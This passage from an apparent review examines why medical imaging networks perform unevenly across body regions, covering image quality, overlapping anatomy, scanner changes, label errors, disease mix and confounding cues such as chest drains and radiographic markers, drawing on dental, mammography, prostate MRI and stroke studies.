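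Much of that error is natural variation between children, which can hide an effect of the angle. Among boys, the standard deviation of the error rose from 13.7 to 14.6 months on the oblique views. An independent error of about 5 months from the angle would produce that rise (√(14.6² − 13.7²) ≈ 5). The boys' mean error rose from 11.2 to 11.8 months, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The girls' mean error fell from 11.0 to 9.9 months, so the two changes nearly cancel out in the overall figures. The team excluded technically poor images, and one member worked for the company that makes the software.

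### What overlap hides

Because each pixel combines everything along the beam's path, diseased and healthy areas can look identical. Suppose disease has removed 2 mm of bone from a path that used to cross 12 mm, while a neighbouring path crosses 10 mm of healthy bone because the structure in front is thinner there. Both paths now cross 10 mm of bone, so their pixels are equally bright, and no processing of those two pixels alone can show which one is diseased.

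Sharpening does not make a lesion easier to distinguish from overlapping anatomy, because it strengthens the edges of both. If the lesion changes brightness by 10 units and overlying bone detail of a similar size varies by 30, doubling the contrast gives 20 and 60, so the lesion's signal is still a third as strong as the bone's. A network can sometimes infer what lies behind the overlap from the surroundings, for example when an outline continues on both sides.

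A second view adds information missing from the first. If a lesion lies 10 mm in front of the structure that obscures it, turning the beam by 20 degrees moves their shadows apart by about 3.6 mm (10 × tan 20°). In *The Detection and Classification of Scaphoid Fractures in Radiograph*, researchers marked fractures that surgeons had confirmed, some of which may have shown in only one of two views. Combining the views significantly raised the share of fractures their network found.

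Overlap can also change the type of disease that software reports. In *Detection of periodontal bone loss patterns and furcation defects from panoramic radiographs*, observers who reviewed the software's errors found that it had labelled some vertical bone loss (which runs down beside a root) as horizontal loss (which lowers the bone evenly) where other structures partly covered the area.

### Upper and lower teeth

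Hoss and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison within the mouth. They trained five CNNs to detect any bone loss on 18,819 periapical radiographs, small images that show a few teeth down to the root tips. Dentists had graded the bone loss in the images. On another 3,000 graded images, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 84.8%, below the 90% the researchers had expected. The table shows the range across the five CNNs for each group of teeth.

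| Teeth | Test images | Share with bone loss | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower front | 272 | 90.8% | 94.9–96.0% | 0.942–0.980 |
| Upper front | 264 | 62.5% | 86.0–88.6% | 0.925–0.959 |
| Lower back | 1,135 | 67.8% | 82.2–86.1% | 0.893–0.930 |
| Upper back | 1,329 | 68.8% | 78.0–80.7% | 0.839–0.868 |

All five CNNs were more accurate on lower teeth than on upper ones. For the front teeth, most of the gap comes from the mix of healthy and diseased images. Only 25 of the 272 lower front images were healthy, so a program that reported bone loss every time would have been 90.8% accurate. If the lower front teeth had the same share of healthy images as the upper front teeth, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the CNNs' accuracy on them would have been 83% to 90%, about the same as on the upper ones. The AUROC was 0.02 to 0.03 higher for the lower front teeth, but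 the margin of error is about as large because so few images were healthy.

The difference in accuracy between upper and lower back teeth is better supported. The AUROC was 0.05 to 0.06 higher for the lower teeth, with a margin of error of about 0.02, although the share of diseased images was almost the same in both jaws. Easier cases do not explain the difference either, because the disease should have been harder to see in the lower jaw. In the whole collection, 28% of the lower back images with bone loss showed moderate or severe loss, compared with 40% of the upper ones.

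Hoss and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to radiographic anatomy. Dentists can more easily aim the beam at right angles to the lower teeth, which distorts them less, while the sinuses and nasal cavity may overlap the upper roots. The study did not test this explanation. It did not relate accuracy to beam angle or overlap, and it excluded distorted images from the start. X-raying the same teeth from two angles would directly test the effect of beam angle.

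The direction the roots point is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy between upper and lower teeth, because the researchers trained the CNNs on images rotated by up to 180 degrees. The agreement of all five CNNs adds less support than it seems to, because they learned from the same images and the same dentists' grades.

Software has since become more accurate overall. *Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software*, a 2025 study, tested a program on periapical radiographs and found that it detected bone loss with 91.1% sensitivity and 93.1% specificity. *Artificial intelligence in periodontics and peri-implant medicine*, a 2026 review, reports accuracy of roughly 85% to 98% across studies. These overall figures do not show whether the accuracy gap between the jaws has closed.

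### Both jaws in one image

A panoramic X-ray machine moves its tube and detector around the head to record all the teeth in a single picture. Only a curved zone is in focus, so teeth look blurred, widened or shortened if the patient's head is too far forward or back. The spine can also cast a shadow over the front teeth.

Lower front teeth were the best group on periapical images but can be among the worst on panoramic ones. Hoss and colleagues cite a panoramic study by Jiang and colleagues in which accuracy on bone loss ranged from 71% to 81% between tooth groups, with low values for upper molars and lower front teeth. The two studies used different networks and patients, but the reversal suggests that accuracy depends on how a tooth is imaged as well as which tooth it is.

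Ong, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fully automated deep learning approach to dental development assessment in panoramic radiographs*, found a similar weakness at the front of the mouth. Using 5,133 images of children aged 4 to 16, they trained networks to grade the development of seven lower teeth. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of answers that are right, was 69 for incisors, 81 for canines, 85 for premolars and 91 for molars.

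Poor positioning, which is common in young children, may have blurred or shortened the incisor roots. Ong and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the errors, along with a shortage of images of the earliest stages. The shortage cannot explain the errors at the second-to-last stage, when the root tip has nearly closed. The network recognized that stage in 36% of incisors, 66% of canines, 73% of premolars and 86% of molars, and it graded most of the other incisors as complete. Blurred root tips would produce this steady decline towards the front of the mouth, but so could the smaller roots of the front teeth.

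Unlike those two studies, *The Influence of Panoramic Radiograph Quality* (Issa, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2026) measured image quality and compared it with the errors made by software, in this case software that finds and numbers teeth. Five assessors scored 424 panoramic images from a Dutch hospital on criteria such as head position, contrast and movement. The software made at least one error on 117 of the images. Images with better overall quality tended to have fewer errors, but the rank correlation was only −0.12, so quality accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in the error ranking.

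Some individual criteria had stronger links. The correlation was −0.25 for the use of a bite block, which holds the head in position, and −0.17 for correct placement from front to back. Contrast had no significant link. The strongest correlation, −0.31, was with the number of teeth the patient had, which is not a measure of image quality. A patient who has lost front teeth may be unable to grip a bite block, so part of the block's apparent benefit could come from having more teeth. Issa and colleagues examined each factor separately, so their analysis can't show whether it does.

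The software made 190 errors in the upper jaw and 130 in the lower, a difference in the same direction as the bone-loss gap. But the errors clustered, with up to 24 on one image, and the researchers excluded images too poor for either the software or the assessors to read. Finding a tooth is also easier than judging the bone around it, so distortion might harm diagnosis more than these correlations suggest.

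### Distorted images of implants

The main evidence that distortion does little harm comes from dental implants, the metal posts that replace tooth roots. Dentists sometimes have to identify a patient's implant from an X-ray because the records are missing. Lee, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Identification of dental implant systems from low-quality and distorted dental radiographs*, trained a CNN on 156,965 images and tested it on 586 poor-quality ones showing nine types of implant. It identified 95.1% correctly, while five gum specialists averaged 37.2%.

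| Defect | Images | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beam not at right angles to the implant | 371 | 3.2% |
| Overexposure | 152 | 2.6% |
| Tip of the implant cut off | 49 | 0.0% |
| Foreign object in the image | 14 | 7.4% |

The failure rates did not differ significantly, but two of the groups are so small that only a large difference could be detected. Only the first defect is a distortion of shape. The figures also conflict, since the four rates give about 17 errors in 586 images, while an accuracy of 95.1% gives 29.

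Implants are easier to recognize than disease because they are dense metal with a manufactured shape that is the same in every patient, and much of their outline stays visible when the beam is tilted. Early bone loss is a small change in a structure that varies from person to person. Lee and colleagues' CNN performed well on tilted views, but they had no undistorted images of the same implants for comparison, so it is unclear how many of its errors the tilt caused.

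## Do networks make more errors on the poor images that hospitals really produce?

In controlled experiments, researchers degrade a good image in one way, by a known amount. In a hospital, several things can go wrong at once, staff repeat or discard the worst images, and the patients who are hardest to image are often the sickest. A network may therefore make more or fewer errors on real poor images than on artificially blurred ones.

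### How simulated damage can mislead

Real image defects often share a cause. A large patient needs a longer exposure, which leaves more time for movement, and also scatters more radiation, which lowers contrast. Suppose a fracture line is 60 units darker than the bone around it and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, giving a contrast-to-noise ratio of 6. The ratio falls to 3 if blur halves the contrast or if the noise doubles, and to 1.5 if both happen. A network might pass separate tests of blur and noise, yet miss the line in a radiograph with both.

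Software blur also differs from the blur that a moving patient causes. Movement blurs the anatomy but not the random noise from photons, while software blurs both. If the noise in each pixel is independent of its neighbours, a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel leaves 68% of the contrast of a line two pixels wide, but only 28% of the noise. In the example, the ratio of contrast to noise would rise from 6 to about 14.5, whereas movement that blurred the line equally would lower it to about 4.

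Selection also limits what researchers can measure. *AI-based image quality assessment of positioning in mammography* describes guidelines that allow no more than 3% of screening images to be "inadequate", the lowest of four grades. Failures on so few images would barely lower a network's overall sensitivity, and they would be hard to measure separately. In a study with 1,000 cancers, only about 30 would be on inadequate images. If the network found half of those, the margin of error on that 50% sensitivity would be 18 percentage points.

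Many researchers remove poor images before testing. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening* excluded low-quality mammograms, and *Development and clinical utility analysis of a prostate zonal segmentation model* excluded scans on which artefacts obscured the boundary between the prostate's zones. Both studies' results apply only to images that people could read.

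The poor images that stay in a hospital's archive may also come from unusual patients. A radiographer can repeat a bad image of a healthy volunteer, but not always one of a patient who is in pain or can't hold still. Suppose a network finds 95% of large lesions and 60% of small ones, whatever the image quality. If 30% of the lesions on good scans are large, its sensitivity on those scans is 70.5%. If 70% of the lesions on poor scans are large, because those patients are sicker, its sensitivity on them is 84.5%. Poor quality would appear to help the network, although it has no effect. If small lesions were instead more common on poor scans than on good ones, poor quality would appear to do harm.

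### The same lesion on better and worse images

One way to remove differences between patients is to show readers the same lesion at several levels of quality. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025) describes how Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues did this with 80 screening mammograms, 40 of them malignant. They simulated five defects that are common in clinics: lower spatial resolution, two kinds of noise, and too much or too little contrast. For each defect, "acceptable" images had the lowest quality that radiologists would accept, and "unacceptable" images had a realistic quality that they would reject.

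Two commercial AI systems and thirteen breast radiologists from five countries rated how likely each mammogram was to show cancer. The table shows their AUROCs.

| Image quality | Radiologists | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Acceptable | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Unacceptable | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

Both systems lost accuracy even on images that radiologists would accept. But System B ranked the unacceptable images better than the radiologists ranked the reference images. A system can therefore be more sensitive to image quality than radiologists and still be more accurate than they are.

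An AUROC of 0.72 measured on 40 malignant and 40 other mammograms has a margin of error of about 0.11. The drops are more certain than this suggests because each system read the same mammograms at every quality level, but Verboom plans a larger test. The radiologists' average stayed steady, but some of their individual decisions changed. On unacceptable images, they made the same recall decision in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for System A and 78% for System B. System A's rate was significantly lower than the radiologists', while System B's difference from them could be due to chance.

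A study of skin lesions also found that a network depended more on image quality than clinicians did. HCPLive's *Study Highlights Necessity of Image Quality for Deep Learning Model Diagnostic Success* reports on the work of A. I. Oloruntoba and colleagues, who collected three images of differing quality for each of 101 lesions. The images came from a Danish project in remote dermatology. Some had been processed to imitate the high dynamic range setting of smartphones, which evens out light and dark areas. The researchers invited 42 dermatologists and trainees to classify the lesions in two sessions at least six weeks apart, to reduce the chance that they would recognize a lesion.

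The clinicians were better than the CNN at telling benign lesions from malignant ones on low- and medium-quality images, and about as good on high-quality ones. The CNN was significantly better than the clinicians at choosing among eight disease categories on high-quality images. The smartphone-style processing lowered the accuracy of both. Unlike the radiologists in Verboom's test, the clinicians also did best on high-quality images, where 70.2% of their benign-or-malignant answers were correct.

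*External Validation of a Previously Developed Deep Learning-based Prostate Lesion Detection Algorithm* (Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues, 2024) compared two prostate MRI scans from each of 201 men, one done at an outside institution and one at the US National Cancer Institute. The scans differed in ways that are ordinary in clinical practice. An AI tool found 54 of 89 clinically significant cancers (61%) on the outside scans and 70 (79%) on the institute's own.

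Image quality probably explains part of this gap. On the outside scans, the tool found more lesions when the diffusion-weighted images, which show how freely water moves through tissue, had better quality. The odds ratio was 1.53, which would raise a detection rate of 40% to about 50%. Lesion size mattered more, with an odds ratio of 3.96. For the significant cancers alone, the researchers report that detection was linked to lesion size and the time between the two scans, but not to image quality.

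The design also favoured the institute's own scans. A radiologist identified the lesions on those scans, so tumours visible only on the outside scans would not have counted. The median interval between the scans was 182 days, long enough for some tumours to grow before the second scan. The tool found more of the significant cancers on the outside scans when the interval was shorter, which is consistent with growth making the later scans easier to read.

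### Scan quality across hospitals

SCARLET-1, a much larger study of prostate MRI, compared accuracy across grades of scan quality. Its protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), describes a system trained on more than 18,000 examinations and tested on patients from three trials in 20 other cities. The researchers decided in advance to compare AUROCs by PI-QUAL, which grades prostate scans as inadequate, acceptable or optimal. They excluded scans that showed only part of the prostate or lacked a required sequence.

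*What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.86, 0.89 and 0.84 in the three trials, whose results *Radiology* published in October 2026. *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 on optimal scans and 0.78 on degraded ones. Age, ethnicity, cancer location and baseline risk changed the average AUROC by only 0.02.

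The true gap between good and poor scans may be larger than 0.10. In the three trials, 33% to 67% of the men had a negative MRI and no biopsy to confirm it, so their diagnosis depended on the same scan that the network read. If a poor scan hid a tumour from both the radiologists and the network, the network's low score would count as correct. Saha and colleagues planned to allow for missed cancers by giving each of these men a probability of having one. They started at 3% and adjusted for the man's age and his level of PSA, a blood protein that often rises with prostate cancer. They did not adjust for scan quality, although radiologists probably miss more tumours on poor scans.

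The gap might also reflect differences between patients or hospitals, and Hall notes that the researchers acknowledged the small size of their subgroups.

Yesil calls image quality "the decisive factor" behind differences in AUROC between 25 clinical sites. The AUROC was below 0.80 at 28% of the sites and at least 0.90 at 32%. Chance could produce much of that spread. PRIME, one of the trials, recruited 476 patients in 18 cities, about 26 per city, and about 30% of the patients had significant cancer. If the true AUROC were 0.86 at every site of that size, roughly a quarter of the measured values would still fall below 0.80, and a third would reach 0.90. The spread would be narrower at larger sites.

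A single-hospital study also found that accuracy rose with image quality. Tiago Coelho and colleagues at Radboud published it in August 2026, and AuntMinnie summarizes it in *AI framework could improve MRI quality control in prostate cancer*. They trained a network to score the quality of T2-weighted scans, the MRI images that show the prostate's anatomy, and applied it to 568 examinations. As they raised the minimum quality score in steps, the AUROC of a separate cancer-detecting network rose from 0.92 to 0.99, and the radiologists' accuracy from 77% to 85%.

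Accuracy rose in these figures because the researchers left out more of the poor scans at each step. The scoring method changed neither the scans nor the readings, although AuntMinnie credits it with the improvement. The radiologists' results also differ from those on Verboom's mammograms, where simulated defects did not change the radiologists' AUROC. Real MRI defects may hide more than the simulated ones did, or the men with poor scans may have been harder to diagnose for other reasons.

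Hospitals can remove much of the variation in prostate MRI quality by changing their scanner settings. Giganti, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Global Variation in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Quality of the Prostate*, found substantial differences in quality between centres around the world. After 36 centres sent in revised scans, 62 of the 64 scanners in the study had the top score for image quality on an earlier version of PI-QUAL. A network's lower accuracy on poor prostate scans therefore doesn't mean that the prostate is inherently hard for it to read.

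### When poor scans show larger lesions

Stroke research offers a real example of poor quality going together with easier cases. Truzman, Lambon Ralph and Halai (2026), in *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net*, trained CNNs to outline the area of the brain that a stroke had damaged. They scored each outline by the Dice coefficient,

Dice = 2 × (volume of overlap) / (volume of the network's outline + volume of the expert's outline),

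which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

The same outlining error lowers Dice more in a small lesion. Suppose the true lesion is a cube 20 mm wide and the network's outline falls 1 mm short on every side, making it 18 mm wide. Dice is then 2 × 5,832 / (8,000 + 5,832) = 0.84. If the lesion is 6 mm wide, the same error gives 2 × 64 / (216 + 64) = 0.46. Truzman and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.49 to 0.74 between lesion volume and Dice in every test on a new collection of scans.

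Researchers used MRIQC, software that calculates measures such as noise and blur from an MRI scan, to assess image quality in three collections of scans, mostly from people whose strokes were months or years old. They combined the measures into five factors, each scaled so that a higher score meant better quality, and compared the factors with each scan's Dice score, which measures how closely the network's outline matches the reference outline. Three of the five factors correlated significantly with Dice, with correlations from −0.28 to 0.29. On at least one factor, then, scans with better quality tended to have less accurate outlines.

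When the researchers tested their best network on collections it had not been trained on, it did better on ARC, which had noisier scans with less distinct tissue boundaries, than on CCNRP, which had cleaner scans. The median Dice was 0.81 on ARC and 0.73 on CCNRP. Lesion size is the likely reason, because ARC had the largest lesions. After the researchers controlled for lesion volume, only one quality factor still correlated significantly with Dice. The correlation was 0.17, so the factor accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ranking. The factor combines sharpness, tissue contrast and other measures that do not all change in the same direction, so it is hard to say which property of the scans matters.

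In the abstract, Truzman and colleagues also conclude that networks trained on poor scans do badly on other collections. The network trained on ARC produced outlines that barely overlapped the experts' on the other collections, with a median Dice of 0.002. But ARC also differed from those collections in lesion size, and all its scans came from one manufacturer's machines. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers acknowledge that their quality analysis does not directly test this conclusion.

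### Changing the scanner

An image can also differ from a network's training images without being poor. In many MRI scans, a tissue's brightness is proportional to e^(−TE/T2), where TE, the echo time, is a scanner setting and T2 is a property of the tissue. If healthy tissue has a T2 of 140 milliseconds and a tumour has one of 80, the healthy tissue is 1.5 times as bright as the tumour at an echo time of 80 milliseconds and 1.9 times as bright at 120. Radiologists can work with either image, but a network trained on one kind may misjudge the other.

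Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, measured this effect in seven public collections. They divided each collection by scanner manufacturer, trained CNNs on one group and tested them on both, and repeated this ten times. The table shows the change in average AUROC on the unfamiliar scanners. Where there are two figures, each is for a network trained on a different group of scanners.

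| Type of scan | Task | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CT | Kidney tumour | −0.056 |
| CT | Malignant lung nodule | −0.032, −0.048 |
| CT | Head and neck tumour | −0.018, −0.015 |
| CT | Virus status of throat cancer | +0.002, +0.013 |
| MRI | Prostate tumour | −0.286, −0.035 |
| MRI | Breast cancer stage | −0.072, +0.005 |
| X-ray | Enlarged heart and related conditions | −0.018, −0.116 |

The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that CT does best because hospitals acquire CT scans in a more standardized way. The explanation is plausible because CT software converts its measurements to a common scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, whereas MRI brightness has no fixed unit.

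The ranking of the three types of scan depends on very few results. The AUROC of one prostate network trained on Siemens scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on scans from other machines, which is no better than guessing. Without that result, the average change for MRI would be −0.034, close to the average for CT. The X-ray figure comes from one collection of chest radiographs. Only the largest prostate drop and the larger chest drop exceeded the variation between the ten runs. Scans from different manufacturers may also come from different hospitals with different patients, so the scanner may not be the only cause of the losses.

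Other prostate tools have kept their accuracy on new machines. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* tested a commercial program on 252 patients scanned on six machines from two manufacturers. The AUROC was 0.91, against 0.95 for radiologists. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* tested a tool on scans from a single manufacturer. Its AUROC was 0.80 at an outside institution, 0.87 at the developers' own and 0.82 on a public collection. The differences were not significant, but the 95% interval for 0.80 ran from 0.74 to 0.85, so a real loss of several hundredths is possible. *T2-weighted imaging-based deep-learning method for noninvasive prostate cancer detection* attributed its tool's losses at another hospital partly to slice thickness, but did not vary the thickness to test this.

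### Real and simulated losses compared

Most of the losses on realistic images are smaller than the loss from the strongest simulated blur.

| Comparison | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scaphoid radiographs, strongest simulated blur (estimated) | −0.16 |
| Mammograms, simulated defects that radiologists accept | −0.04 (both systems) |
| Mammograms, simulated defects that radiologists reject | −0.08 and −0.11 |
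| Prostate MRI in SCARLET-1, degraded scans against optimal ones | −0.10 |
| Prostate MRI at Radboud, lowest quality cut-off against highest | −0.07 |
| Change of scanner manufacturer, average for CT | −0.02 |
| Change of scanner manufacturer, average for MRI | −0.10 |

The figures come from different diseases, networks and kinds of scan, so small differences between them mean little. But the defects that radiologists rejected on mammograms and the degraded prostate scans reduced performance by about the same amount, which suggests that simulations can be realistic when researchers match them to what clinics see. The strongest blur in the scaphoid study reduced performance by about 1.5 to 2 times as much.

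Both kinds of evidence also suggest that lesion size matters. Shrinking mammograms impaired the detection of small masses most, and lesion size was more strongly linked to accuracy than scan quality was in both the stroke study and the study of men scanned twice. The evidence conflicts on how well radiologists read poor images. Their AUROC did not fall on simulated poor mammograms, but they were less accurate on real poor prostate scans.

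None of these studies measured how much poor image quality reduced performance in each anatomical region. SCARLET-1 compared accuracy by the cancer's location within the prostate, but analysed this separately from scan quality. Truzman and colleagues found that networks trained on left-sided and right-sided strokes did about equally well, but they did not break down quality by brain region. Guo and colleagues used images of several organs, but each organ had its own task and networks, so we cannot tell from the performance losses whether poor quality affects one organ more than another.

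The prostate result suggests roughly how much of the gaps between bones image quality could explain. In Rotterdam, the fracture detector's AUROC was 0.83 for ribs and 0.96 for femurs, a gap of 0.13. If poor quality lowered AUROC on bone radiographs as much as it did in SCARLET-1, the gap would be only 0.10 even if every rib image were degraded and every femur image optimal. Either poor quality does more harm on ribs than on prostate scans, or something else makes ribs harder for the detector.

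## What else makes accuracy differ between regions, and how can it be told apart from image quality?

Poor images may explain part of the accuracy gap between ribs and femurs in Rotterdam, but body regions differ in other ways. Radiologists label some regions less reliably than others, the diseases are different, and training sets contain far more images of wrists than of upper arms. Any of these can produce a gap even if image quality is the same across regions.

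### Wrong labels

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, re-read 714 randomly chosen MURA studies without looking at the labels that Stanford's radiologists had given them. The table shows how well those labels matched his readings, which he took as correct. The last column illustrates the accuracy that a flawless network would appear to have if researchers scored it against the Stanford labels and 40% of the studies in every region were truly abnormal (0.4 × sensitivity + 0.6 × specificity).

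| Region | Studies re-read | Sensitivity of labels | Specificity of labels | Apparent accuracy of a flawless network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humerus | 19 | 100% | 92% | 95% |
| Elbow | 70 | 94% | 81% | 86% |
| Hand | 131 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrist | 182 | 63% | 89% | 79% |
| Finger | 126 | 72% | 82% | 78% |
| Forearm | 45 | 56% | 90% | 76% |
| Shoulder | 141 | 82% | 64% | 71% |

Oakden-Rayner gives an overall sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 75%, but the regional figures average about 75% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, so he probably swapped the two.

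Label errors alone could therefore make a flawless network look 15 points worse on shoulders than on elbows. But they do not explain why the network that Shah and colleagues tested on MURA's public images was 10 to 12 points less accurate on fingers and hands than on wrists, because the labels for all three were about equally reliable. That network also agreed with 81% of the shoulder labels, more than a flawless network would. The two samples differ, which may account for this, but a network can also learn the mistakes in its training labels. Oakden-Rayner warns that test results then look good while the network performs poorly on patients.

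Label quality depended heavily on the type of abnormality. Of the studies with fractures, 92% were labeled abnormal, compared with 85% of those with metal hardware and only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease, the wear that comes with age. One likely reason is that radiologists write reports to answer a doctor's question, and worn joints in an older patient are often irrelevant to that question.

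Some of the apparent errors may be Oakden-Rayner's own. He was the only reader, and MURA's public images are smaller than the originals that the hospital's radiologists saw. For most of the shoulder studies that the radiologists had labelled abnormal and he considered normal, he could find nothing wrong. The figures for the forearm and humerus are based on too few studies to be reliable.

### A different mix of disease

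A network can detect each disease equally well in two regions and still score lower on the region with more of the diseases that are hard to detect. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) trained a DenseNet on 13,942 MURA studies labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", then tested it on the 714 re-read studies. The AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for hardware and 0.76 for degenerative disease.

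Degenerative disease is subtle, and the labels probably made it even harder to detect. If 40% of worn joints are labelled "normal", the network learns to ignore them.

The effect on a whole region follows from the definition of AUROC as the probability that a random diseased case outscores a random healthy one. If a share *w*ₖ of the region's abnormal images show disease *k*, a random abnormal image shows that disease with probability *w*ₖ, so

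AUROC of the region = Σ *w*ₖ × AUROCₖ.

In a hypothetical example, two regions have equally sharp images and similar healthy cases, and a model detects hardware with an AUROC of 0.98 and degenerative disease with an AUROC of 0.76 in both. In the first region, 60% of the abnormal studies show hardware and 40% show degenerative disease, so the overall AUROC is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.89. In the second, the shares are 20% and 80%, and the overall AUROC is 0.80. The gap of 0.09 comes entirely from the mix of abnormalities.

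Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar effect within the hip. A network with an AUROC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of one uncommon type and 90.0% of the subtle ones. They reported such differences of up to 20%, and *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* reports that some exceed 20%. Researchers can test for this cause by comparing regions one disease at a time, if the diseases are labelled.

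### Clues that are not disease

Radiographers usually place a marker on a radiograph to distinguish left from right, and sometimes to identify themselves. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes how Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his colleagues tested whether networks use these markers. They trained three CNNs on MURA: one on the original images, one on images with a black box over the markers, and one on the markers alone.

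The markers alone gave an AUROC of 0.638, better than chance, so some markers were more common on abnormal images. A radiologist also inspected 500 heatmaps, which highlight the areas that most influenced a network's answer. For the CNN trained on the original images, 89% of the heatmaps emphasized the markers. With the markers covered, 91% emphasized the bones and other anatomy.

Covering the markers raised the AUROC only from 0.844 to 0.857. Markers could still distort a comparison between regions if they correlate with disease in one region but not in another, because the network would then get some answers right in the first region without reading the bone.

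Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung, by inserting a drain. In the chest radiographs that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 80% of the images with a pneumothorax also showed a drain. The network's AUROC for detecting pneumothorax was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one, who still need a diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noticed the drains by looking through the network's errors. Slice discovery automates part of that search. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, applied it to two chest collections in four steps:

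1. They recorded the network's internal description of each image, the set of numbers that its final layer receives.
2. They compressed each description to 128 numbers.
3. Clustering software grouped images with similar descriptions, handling diseased and healthy images separately.
4. They ranked the groups by the Brier score, the average of (score − label)², where the label is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease.

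People compare the best and worst groups to find what distinguishes them. Here the groups differed in how many images showed a drain, and the network gave higher scores to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

This finding accounted for much of a performance gap between men and women that earlier researchers had noticed but could not explain. Among patients without a pneumothorax in one collection, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The network's AUROC differed between the sexes on the ordinary test set (*p* < 0.001), but the difference was no longer significant after Olesen and colleagues rebuilt the set so that drains were equally common in men and women (*p* > 0.1). A small gap could remain.

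A plaster cast or a metal plate could have the same effect on a comparison between two body regions, but slice discovery may not detect this. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simpler form of clustering on MURA, the groups with the most and the fewest errors had nearly the same share of images with hardware, 29% and 26%.

### A network with no weak subgroup

A program can be similarly accurate across patient subgroups. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial program on 2,557 chest examinations labelled by three specialist radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the dangerous kind that pushes the heart and windpipe sideways. They then tested it separately on patients without a drain, patients without fractures, patients without air under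 the skin, and patients who were not upright. In every subgroup, any drop in AUROC was within 0.05, the largest loss they had set as acceptable.

That margin is wide for such an accurate program. A fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would raise the chance of ranking a healthy patient above a diseased one from 1.9% to 6.9%. The subgroups were also small, with 64 simple and 19 tension cases among the patients who were not upright. The test images came from the same population as the training images. Seah works for the company that makes the program.

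Seah and colleagues credit the training labels, which covered 124 findings, including drains and fractures. They point out that the largest drop was in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup the labels did not cover. Another possible reason they mention is that air around the lung is harder to see when a patient lies down, and may not be visible at all.

### Few training images, or a hard region

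The number of training images may explain some of the difference between regions, but the evidence from MURA is inconsistent. Across its seven regions, the rank correlation between the number of training studies and accuracy is 0.57 for the 2017 network, which could easily be chance, and −0.14 for the one that Shah and colleagues built. Olesen and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest networks did better on whichever sex supplied more of the training images, but large gaps between the sexes sometimes remained after the researchers balanced the numbers.

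A more direct check is to train several copies of the network on different samples of the images. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* links under-representation to high variance, so the copies' predictions would differ for a region with too few images. If the copies all make the same mistakes, wrong labels or missing information are more likely causes, and more images of the same kind would probably not help.

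Some regions may be hard for any reader. The radiologists in the MURA study also did worst on fingers, and the clinicians who tested BoneView missed most broken ribs. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that gaps should be expected even from the best possible network, one that gives every patient the true probability of disease for an image like theirs. Suppose that 5% of the images in one region, and 25% of those in another, contain nothing that shows whether there is a fracture. The best possible network would make more errors in the second region, however many images it had learned from. Only better information, such as a second view or a CT scan, could close that gap.

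Overlapping anatomy removes information from a radiograph, as blur does, so its effect on accuracy partly overlaps with that of image quality. A hospital can correct blur by retaking the radiograph, but the heart will still overlap the ribs.

### Holding other factors constant

Regression estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. For a comparison between body regions, researchers could fit a formula such as

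log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × region + *b*₂ × sharpness + *b*₃ × disease type,

where *p* is the probability that the network misses a fracture. If *b*₁ stays large after sharpness and disease type enter the formula, those two factors do not account for the gap.

Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method on mammograms from EMBED, a large American collection, in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*. Their CNN distinguished normal patches of the breast from patches that radiologists had flagged, with an AUROC of 0.975 on 13,390 test patches. They then fitted one regression to the missed patches and another to the false alarms, and included race, age and breast density in both.

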